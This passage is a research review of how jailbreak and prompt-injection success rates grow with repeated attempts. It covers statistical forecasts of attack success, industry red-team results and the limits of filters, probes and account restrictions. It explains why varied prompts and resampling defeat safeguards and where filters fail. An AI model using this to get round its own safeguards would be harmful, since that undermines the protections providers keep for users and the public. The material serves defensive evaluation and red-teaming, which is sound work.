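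It is also unclear how this direction relates to the one other researchers associate with refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes the usual method, which subtracts a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful ones. From the resulting directions, researchers then choose the one whose removal reduces refusals most. Biroli instead fitted the predictive direction to differences in p between variants of the same request. To test whether small character changes weaken the usual refusal signal, researchers would need to measure it in many altered versions of a request and compare it with each version's p.

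## Statistical forecasts of success at large numbers of attempts

An attacker can automate tens of thousands of attempts on one request. A tester with hundreds of requests and several models can rarely run that many on each, so several groups have tried to forecast ASR@N at large N from a much smaller test. The single-request formula isn't enough, because each request in a set has its own success probability per attempt, p.

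### Why the hardest requests set the pace

Suppose a set contains equal numbers of requests with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives a mean of about 0.028. The table compares this set with one in which every request has p = 0.028.

| Attempts | Mixed set | Every request at 0.028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, almost all the requests in the uniform set are broken. In the mixed set, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more group of requests, and after 1,000 attempts nearly all the unbroken requests are in the two hardest groups.

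Schaeffer and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem. After N attempts, most requests with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share with p below 1/N shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^b, the share yet to succeed follows a power law with exponent b. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law for the whole set implies that the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

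The same pattern appeared when small open models attempted 128 mathematics problems, so it isn't unique to jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design is partly responsible, because designers deliberately choose problems of varying difficulty. If so, the exponent depends as much on which requests were chosen as on the model.

### Fitting a straight line

Hughes and colleagues had already found such a pattern in their Best-of-N results, which they fitted with

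−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

Plotted against N with logarithmic scales on both axes, −log(ASR) is a straight line with slope −b, so each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−b). When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the unbroken share. At 90% success, −log(ASR) is 0.105 and the unbroken share is 0.10. For text attacks, Schaeffer and colleagues list values of b from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini.

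Two points are enough to draw the line. The forecasts below use only the reported success rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 | Forecast for 10,000 | Reported at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 88% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 51% | 50% |

This agreement is better than a tester could expect in practice, because Hughes and colleagues calculated the rates at small N by resampling the records of the full runs. The figures at 100 and 1,000 attempts therefore already contain information about later successes. In a fairer test, they fitted the line to only the first 1,000 attempts, and the forecasts missed the final rates by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The error was 4.4 points for text at 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech at 7,200 attempts.

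The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. One reason is that the resampling assigns p = 0 to any request that never succeeds in the first 1,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues gave these requests small positive probabilities instead, the error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, however, the same change made the forecasts too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast depends heavily on assumptions about requests that have never succeeded, and the data contain little information about them.

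Another weakness is that each run stopped at its first success. If that success came on attempt n, the natural estimate of p is 1/n, which is too high on average. For a request with p = 0.001, the estimates average about 0.007. Stopping early saves money but makes it harder to estimate how p varies. Schaeffer and colleagues think stopping early explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less closely on the jailbreak data than on the mathematics data.

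### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues start from the distribution of p instead of the curve. Their method, SABER, assumes that the values of p across a set of requests follow a beta distribution, with a density proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

The parameter α controls how many requests have p close to zero. The smaller it is, the more very hard requests the set contains.

To find the unbroken share after N attempts, one averages (1 − p)^N over this density. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral keeps its form and has an exact solution:

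1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls as N^(−α). This matches the result of Schaeffer and colleagues, with α in place of b.

A tester can avoid β by starting from a measured rate. If n is the number of attempts already made on each request, dividing the formula for N by the formula for n gives

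ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 50% and α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which reduces it from 50% to 20%. The forecast for ASR@1,000 is therefore 80%.

The tester estimates α by finding the parameters that make the observed success counts on the requests most likely. This method treats zero successes in 100 attempts as evidence that p is small. The naive method instead puts each observed success rate into the single-request formula and averages the results, so it takes p to be exactly zero for a request with no successes and predicts that the request will never succeed.

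Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations to measure the true rates, then forecast ASR@1,000 from random samples of 100 attempts. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. Its largest error was for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Most of its other errors were also underestimates.

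The test can also be fairly small. With about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave a mean error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for twenty on each of 40 requests and 3.4 for five on each of 159.

### What α means, and why rankings can reverse

Feng and colleagues remark that when α is small, risk "amplifies rapidly with N". Their own formula implies the opposite. A small α means many very hard requests and therefore slow growth, as these forecasts from ASR@100 = 50% show:

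| α | ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 10 million |
| 0.4 | 80% | about 32,000 |
| 0.8 | 92% | about 1,800 |

The last column also shows that α needs to be estimated precisely, because an error that moves the forecast success rate by 12 points changes the required number of attempts by a factor of more than ten.

The measurements support the formula too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the fitted α was 0.37 for random text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, the model trained to write attacks. The fitted distributions give these success rates:

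| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random text changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

These figures show the same reversal by the 15th attempt described earlier. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for the other attack. ADV-LLM's prompts work very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, and more attempts help little with the second group. A benchmark that allows one attempt per request would therefore rank these two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

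### Forecasting the most effective prompts

These forecasts cover more attempts on the same requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead study what happens as the number of different prompts grows. They measure p for each prompt in a small sample, then forecast the largest p in a much larger sample.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It predicts that −log of the largest p shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts has p = 0.0001 and the best of 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 prompts, would multiply it by 0.75 again, giving 2.25, or p of about 0.006. The method fits this power law to the ten most effective prompts in the sample.

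Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on prompts written by a language model to obtain information about 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some must have missed by far more. Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the largest p would exceed 0.5 75% of the time.

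When an attacker varies one request, a forecast of this kind can partly correct for the rare, effective variants that a small test misses. Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one success when many different prompts are each tried once. This chance could be high even when no prompt had a high p. For example, if 10,000 prompts each have p = 0.0002, the chance is 86%.

Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to their estimates for reworded requests. If a share s of all prompts has p above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has p above it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. They used 30% of their 7,725 prompts to forecast the rest, a group only 2.3 times as large, so their extrapolation was much shorter than the one Jones and colleagues attempted.

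### When growth becomes exponential

A power law requires some requests to have p extremely close to zero. If even the hardest request has a p above some minimum, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a summary published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, give a formula that covers both cases. For large N, the unbroken share is approximately

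C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

Here ν has the same role as α, and e^(−μ) is the upper limit, across requests, on the probability of a safe answer. If that probability can be arbitrarily close to 1, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If the hardest request has p = 0.001, μ is also about 0.001. The exponential factor is then 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 5,000.

In their experiments on Llama and OLMo models, success on unaltered requests followed a power law, but adding text optimised to weaken refusal could make success grow exponentially. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent clearly away from a straight line, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight. They explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model in which some requests remain almost perfectly safe under a weak attack but not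 under a strong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the one exception in the Best-of-N data. Success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and the attack succeeded on every request within the limit of 10,000 attempts, according to the automatic judge's labels. The set therefore had no tail of very hard requests.

A straight line over a limited range doesn't rule out an exponential regime later. If μ is 0.00001, a test with 1,000 attempts per request will show almost no bend, but by 100,000 attempts the exponential factor will have cut the share of requests not yet jailbroken by nearly two thirds. A forecast based on the power law alone would then underestimate the success rate.

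### What this implies for plain and varied sampling

Under plain resampling, the slope depends on how p is distributed across requests; with varied prompts, it depends on how m is distributed. If variation multiplied every request's chance of success by ten, the attacker would need a tenth as many attempts, but the exponent α would stay the same. For α to rise, variation has to increase the chance of success by a larger factor for the hardest requests than for the others.

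Hughes and colleagues found steeper lines for varied prompts than for plain repeats on every model, but this doesn't show that α rose. Suppose that p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and a mean of 0.0001, and that variation makes every request ten times as likely to succeed:

| | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | Slope of −log(ASR) between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeats | 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.24 |
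| Varied prompts | 4.6% | 28% | 0.38 |

The line for varied prompts is steeper only because they are further along the same curve. The two methods have to be compared at equal success rates, or by the share of requests still unbroken after a large number of attempts.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison between plain repeats and random text changes. In Beyer and colleagues' test of plain repeats at temperature 1, the share of requests still unbroken fell from 69% after 10 attempts to 29% after 1,000, which corresponds to an α of about 0.2. For random text changes, Feng and colleagues estimated α at 0.54 with one judge and 0.81 with the other. At these rates, about two thirds of unbroken requests remain so after each tenfold increase in plain repeats, compared with 15% to 29% when the text changes each time.

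This suggests that variation helps most with the hardest requests, at least on this model. But the two studies used different selections of requests and different judges, and Vega and colleagues found that altered prompts cause more false alarms, which would exaggerate the difference.

At temperature 0 with exact greedy decoding, repeating the same prompt gives the same output each time, so the success curve is flat and there is no trend to extrapolate. Success with varied prompts can still follow a power law.

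### Judge errors grow with the number of attempts

Even rare false positives add up over many attempts. If 0.1% of attempts are wrongly marked as successful jailbreaks, about 39% of requests that never produce a harmful response will be marked as successful at least once in 500 attempts.

False alarms inflate ASR@N most when they are spread evenly over the requests. If the same average rate came from a tenth of the requests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 10% of all requests would be wrongly counted as broken. To correct ASR@N, testers therefore need to know which requests cause the errors as well as the average error rate.

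False alarms also change the shape of the curve. With a false-alarm rate f, the measured unbroken share is the true share multiplied by (1 − f)^N, which is nearly the exponential factor in Halder and colleagues' formula with μ = f. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would make a true power law look like exponential growth. The judge in Halder and colleagues' main experiments was Mistral-7B, a small open model. If the added attack text led to more answers that Mistral-7B wrongly flagged, false alarms could explain part of the bend, so researchers need to check the flagged answers before attributing the bend to the attacked model.

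The manual review by Hughes and colleagues largely corrects for false alarms, but it distorts the forecast in another way. The team did not resume runs that had stopped at a false alarm, so those requests counted as unbroken from then on. They attribute the apparent levelling-off on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N to this. Reviewers also saw only flagged answers, so they couldn't find harmful answers that the judge had missed.

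Feng and colleagues used only automatic judges, the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written grading instructions. The classifier gave the higher success rate at 1,000 attempts in all six pairings of attack and model. The gap was largest for random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, where the classifier gave 97.6% and GPT-4.1-mini gave 88.0%, a difference nearly six times SABER's average error. SABER accurately predicts how many requests a given judge will flag, but the choice of judge can change the measured rate by more than the forecast error.

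### Limits of the forecasts

Like the single-request formula, all of these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This assumption fails if an attacker learns from failed attempts.

Published tests of success-rate forecasts extrapolate only about tenfold, from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 in Hughes and colleagues' work and from 100 to 1,000 in SABER's main test. Nobody has checked a forecast for a million attempts in this way. The beta distribution is also only approximate. It passed statistical checks in nine of SABER's 12 combinations, and the other three tended to have too many requests with p near 0 or 1.

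Requests with p exactly 0 cause a different problem. A hard filter, or a sampling rule that discards every token leading to compliance, could make some requests impossible to break by repetition. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of the requests never succeeds, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Starting again from ASR@100 = 50% with α = 0.4, the forecasts are:

| Attempts | No unbreakable requests | 10% unbreakable |
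|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 87% |

A tester who makes 100 attempts per request can hardly tell a per-attempt success probability (p) of 0 from one of 0.00001, because both will almost certainly produce no successes. The difference is large for a defender, since an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts would break a request with p = 0.00001 about 63% of the time, but would never break one with p = 0.

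## Evidence from deployed systems and defences

Commercial products usually have safeguards besides the model itself. The provider may screen each request, send suspicious ones to a different model, check the answer before showing it, and track how often an account tries. These safeguards lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Some also make attempts depend on one another, which violates the independence assumption behind 1 − (1 − p)^N.

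Developers have begun to publish success rates for repeated attempts, but mainly for prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read during a task, such as an email. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the instruction. These rates show how success grows with the number of attempts against 2026 systems, but they don't measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests from its user, because the user in these tests hasn't made any.

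### Injection attacks with up to 200 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and others. It consists of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, and the attacks don't adapt to the model under test.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
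|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking filters but without defences specific to injection, and tested the others through public interfaces that may have had extra safeguards.

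Success grows far more slowly over repeated attempts than a constant success probability p would imply. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance on each attempt, the rate after 100 attempts would be 99%.

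Gray Swan also trains an attack program, Shade, to search for injections that work. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. A later version of Shade had longer and more varied training. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the exact system they are attacking. The table shows results for models that reason before answering, with and without probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

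| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, first Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, first Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

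The probes cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt by a factor of more than four against both attackers. But they protected only two more scenarios against the stronger attacker, because an attacker who succeeds one time in eight will almost always succeed within 200 tries.

Successes also cluster in particular scenarios. If each of the 40 scenarios had p = 2.05%, 200 attempts at each would break about 39 of them, but the first Shade broke 18. In a similar test where the model operates a computer's screen, Opus 5 followed the injected instruction five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, the chance of all five falling in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000. An average p therefore overstates how many scenarios an attacker can break and understates the danger in the weakest ones.

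Models that control a screen have become considerably more resistant to attacks during the year. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), with or without probes. The attacks may have changed between the two tests.

Fable's figures describe a whole system, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers many of the requests that Fable's filters flag. When a filter redirects a request, protection depends on how well the model that takes over resists the attack. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and every successful attack went through it. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker.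 This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the filters determined which requests it received.

### What single-attempt refusal rates leave open

For harmful requests from the user, developers still mostly publish an average over single attempts. Anthropic sent 61 malicious coding prompts to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and repeated each prompt ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so it did not refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs.

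That average is compatible with an ASR@10 anywhere from about 10% to 97%. Ten attempts would break about 10% of the prompts if the failures all came from the same six, and 97% (59 of the 61) if they were spread as widely as possible. If every prompt had the same p and attempts were independent, the figure would be 64%. Anthropic could calculate the true value from the runs it has already made.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a single refusal rate doesn't show how many requests would succeed after repeated attempts. With ten attempts per request, 8.5% of requests would succeed at least once if the same ones succeeded every time, but 59% would if every request had an independent 8.5% chance on each attempt.

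*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A defender also needs to know whether the filter fails at random, in which case an attacker could succeed by trying again, or only on a few particular requests.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) argue that the success rate of single-message attacks may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. The closed models they tested ranked differently on safety when they added conversations of several messages. Like other multi-turn comparisons, this one doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

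### Temperature and reasoning in current products

Some providers don't let users choose the temperature of a reasoning model. In 2024, for example, OpenAI fixed it at 1 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The rules differ between products and model versions, so testers have to check each one.

If a provider served every answer at temperature 0, attackers would lose most of what they gain from resending the same prompt. Varying the prompt would still work, because each altered request gets its own greedy answer. Attackers could also share any prompt that succeeded, since it would usually work again. The setting would also make the service worse for ordinary users, since someone who asks for a second draft of a poem would get the first one back.

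Users of Anthropic's API can't turn off Fable 5.1's reasoning, so each repeat of a request can produce a new chain of thought and perhaps a different decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that repeating requests had this effect in open models.

In Anthropic's injection tests, turning reasoning on lowered the stronger Shade attacker's average success rate from 40% to 19% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5, but raised it from 85% to 91% on Opus 5. These averages don't show how often the same prompt gets different outcomes. To measure that, a tester would have to resend each prompt many times with reasoning on.

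The tester should also record the settings that the interface actually applied. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because the default had changed.

### Checking the request before the model sees it

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, the source of the 795,000 altered prompts discussed earlier, puts a second language model in front of the one that answers. This evaluator reasons step by step about whether the request asks for something dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick the model, then ends with yes or no.

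An evaluator's verdict on the same request can vary from run to run, so the software collects five verdicts when the evaluator is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 when it is Llama 3 8B. Each yes adds 2 points, each no subtracts 1, and a positive total blocks the request, so two yes verdicts out of five are enough, or nine out of 25. If an evaluator returned yes for a harmful request 70% of the time, one check would miss the request 30% of the time, and five checks under this rule would miss it 3% of the time.

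The team tested both evaluators on six sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Claude blocked | Llama blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Successful prompts published by Hughes and colleagues | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| New altered prompts that jailbroke Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New altered prompts that failed to | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Altered prompts chosen at random | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
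| Ordinary harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

As an evaluator, the small Llama model blocked 998 of the 1,000 altered prompts that had jailbroken the same model as an assistant. It could evidently still recognise the altered requests as dangerous, so a lack of understanding does not explain why it failed to refuse them.

The defence wrongly blocked one of 250 harmless questions, which was about meeting women. With so few harmless prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama. The provider also has to pay for several extra model calls per request, though *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* shows that about 12 votes from Llama did nearly as well as 25.

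The main objection is that nobody had selected these prompts to get past the evaluator. An attacker who knew about the evaluator would look for variants that pass it and still work on the model. The researchers argue that such variants are hard to find, because the text has to be clear enough for the model to understand and obscure enough for the evaluator to miss. That is plausible for scrambled text, but they didn't test it in this experiment against an attacker who adapts.

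Filters in real products have blocked many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which are harder for them to handle than ordinary prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and estimated that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company reduced the blocks on biology by about 85% to curb false alarms, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology.

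Balancing resistance to jailbreaks against false alarms has remained difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps strong filters for cybersecurity and biology on the public model and invites organisations in those fields to apply for the less restricted one.

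### Why a filter tends to repeat its mistakes

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* estimates that a Best-of-N attacker would need about 500 times as many attempts against the evaluator, because it lets through roughly one in 500 of the prompts that would otherwise succeed, whatever the request. This estimate would be right if the evaluator's errors were independent and equally common for every request.

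The study's list of errors suggests otherwise. Across the three sets of newly altered prompts, the Claude evaluator missed seven prompts, which were variants of only four of the 159 requests. Three came from one request for hateful text and two from one request for a sexual story. Four of the seven got one yes vote out of five, one short of the two needed to block them. More votes would help with such cases only if the evaluator voted yes on them more than a third of the time in the long run.

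To see how much clustering matters, suppose a filter passes 0.2% of altered prompts on average, the model gives a harmful answer to 3.4% of those that get through, and the attacker makes 10,000 attempts at each request.

| How the filter's errors are distributed | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| It passes 0.2% of the variants of every request | 49% |
| It passes 10% of the variants of one request in 50, and none of the others | 2% |

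The average error rate is the same in both rows, but in the second row, applying the independence formula to that average overstates the attacker's success by a factor of about 25. The few exposed requests are still far more vulnerable than the average suggests, since nearly all of them would be jailbroken within the first 2,000 attempts.

Errors repeat even more consistently under plain resampling. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict gives the attacker one chance, however often they resend the request, but an evaluator that samples its verdicts, as this one does, gives them a new chance each time. A provider could prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical text.

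Clustering also makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. Anthropic tested prompt injections in 110 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without its special safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in just ten scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.3%. But if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the ten repeats add little information, and the tester can conclude with the same confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such scenarios are vulnerable.

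### Normalising the input

A provider can also try to undo the alterations by correcting spelling and capitalisation, or by having a model rephrase the request. If this worked perfectly, every variant would become the same text. Varying the prompt would then have the same effect as resampling a single prompt, and at temperature 0 the attacker would gain almost nothing from further attempts.

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* proposes changing the wording of requests, for example by translating them into another language and back, but gives no test results for this defence. It would hinder legitimate users on tasks where the exact text matters, including programming, proofreading and quotation.

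A rephrasing model can also create the variation it is meant to remove. If it samples its wording, an attacker who sends the same request 500 times can expose the target model to up to 500 different versions. Judging by Angell and colleagues' results for reworded requests, some of those versions could be far riskier than the original. Running the rephrasing model at temperature 0 would avoid most of this variation.

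### Training the model on attacks

Training on altered or hostile inputs is meant to make each prompt variant less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns by self-play, improving as it competes against models that are learning to resist it. OpenAI built it because people could not find weaknesses fast enough and its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used robustness tests.

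OpenAI also credits new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks. The model failed to refuse 8.5% of test requests, down from 41% for the comparison model, a factor of nearly five, though the two models also differ in other ways. If training lowered every request's chance of success by that factor, an attacker could cancel the gain by making about five times as many attempts. The improvement would hold up better against repeated attempts if training lowered some requests' chance of success to practically zero, but a single refusal rate can't show whether it did.

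Such training can make a model refuse too much. The version of Zephyr that Vega and colleagues tested became more likely to refuse harmless requests that ended in random characters. This isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A remaining objection is that a model learns to resist the attacks used in its training, and attackers can look for others.

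### Checking the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks it if it is harmful. In principle, this works well against varied prompts, because a harmful answer is usually normal text even when the request was scrambled.

Checking answers had a weaker measured effect than checking requests. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, the Llama evaluator read the answers to the paper's 1,000 successful prompts and blocked 760 of them. If its misses were independent, an attacker would need only about four times as many attempts. Some of the other 240 answers may have been harmless, because an automatic judge had labelled them as successes. In one supposed success, Llama 3 8B answered a request for the locations of dealers in stolen car parts by suggesting the local chamber of commerce.

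Output checks may be most useful as a second layer. The Llama evaluator caught the answers to all three successful prompts that one of the request filters had missed. Three cases are too few to establish that the two checks fail on different requests. If they tend to fail on the same ones, multiplying their error rates will overstate the combination's safety.

When a model acts on a user's behalf, the provider can check its actions as well as the text. The full safeguards in Anthropic's browsing test combined the probes on incoming content with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. They reduced the number of attempts on which Fable 5.1 failed from 29 to zero, but the published results don't show how much each layer contributed.

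Legitimate users wait longer because the provider has to hold back at least part of the answer until the check is done. A false alarm comes only after the user has waited for the answer.

### Limiting and linking repeated attempts

The safeguards above check one exchange at a time. A provider can also limit N by restricting an account after several suspicious requests, or by treating similar requests in separate chats as one series. For a request with p = 0.001, cutting the number of attempts from 500 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success from 39% to 1%.

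OpenAI has made GPT-6 Astra's safeguards better at taking account of earlier conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly. It has also trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The 91.5% refusal rate doesn't measure the effect of these rules, because it doesn't count how many attempts an account can make before they apply.

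A provider has to keep records to link repeated jailbreak attempts. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers have to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable, which may rule it out for people who handle confidential material.

False alarms build up for honest users just as successes do for attackers. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently, and the provider suspends an account after three flags, about 88% of honest users would be suspended by their 500th request. In practice, the flags would fall mostly on people whose work touches on dangerous subjects, such as security researchers and biologists, while most other users would never be flagged. A rule that counts closely similar requests would suspend fewer of these users, but it could still catch someone who rewords a harmless question because the filter keeps blocking it.

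The main weakness of account limits is that an attacker can open more accounts. With a limit of ten attempts per account, 50 accounts give the attacker the original 500 attempts, unless the provider can tell that the same attacker controls them. Account limits do not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can run it themselves and make as many attempts as their computers allow.
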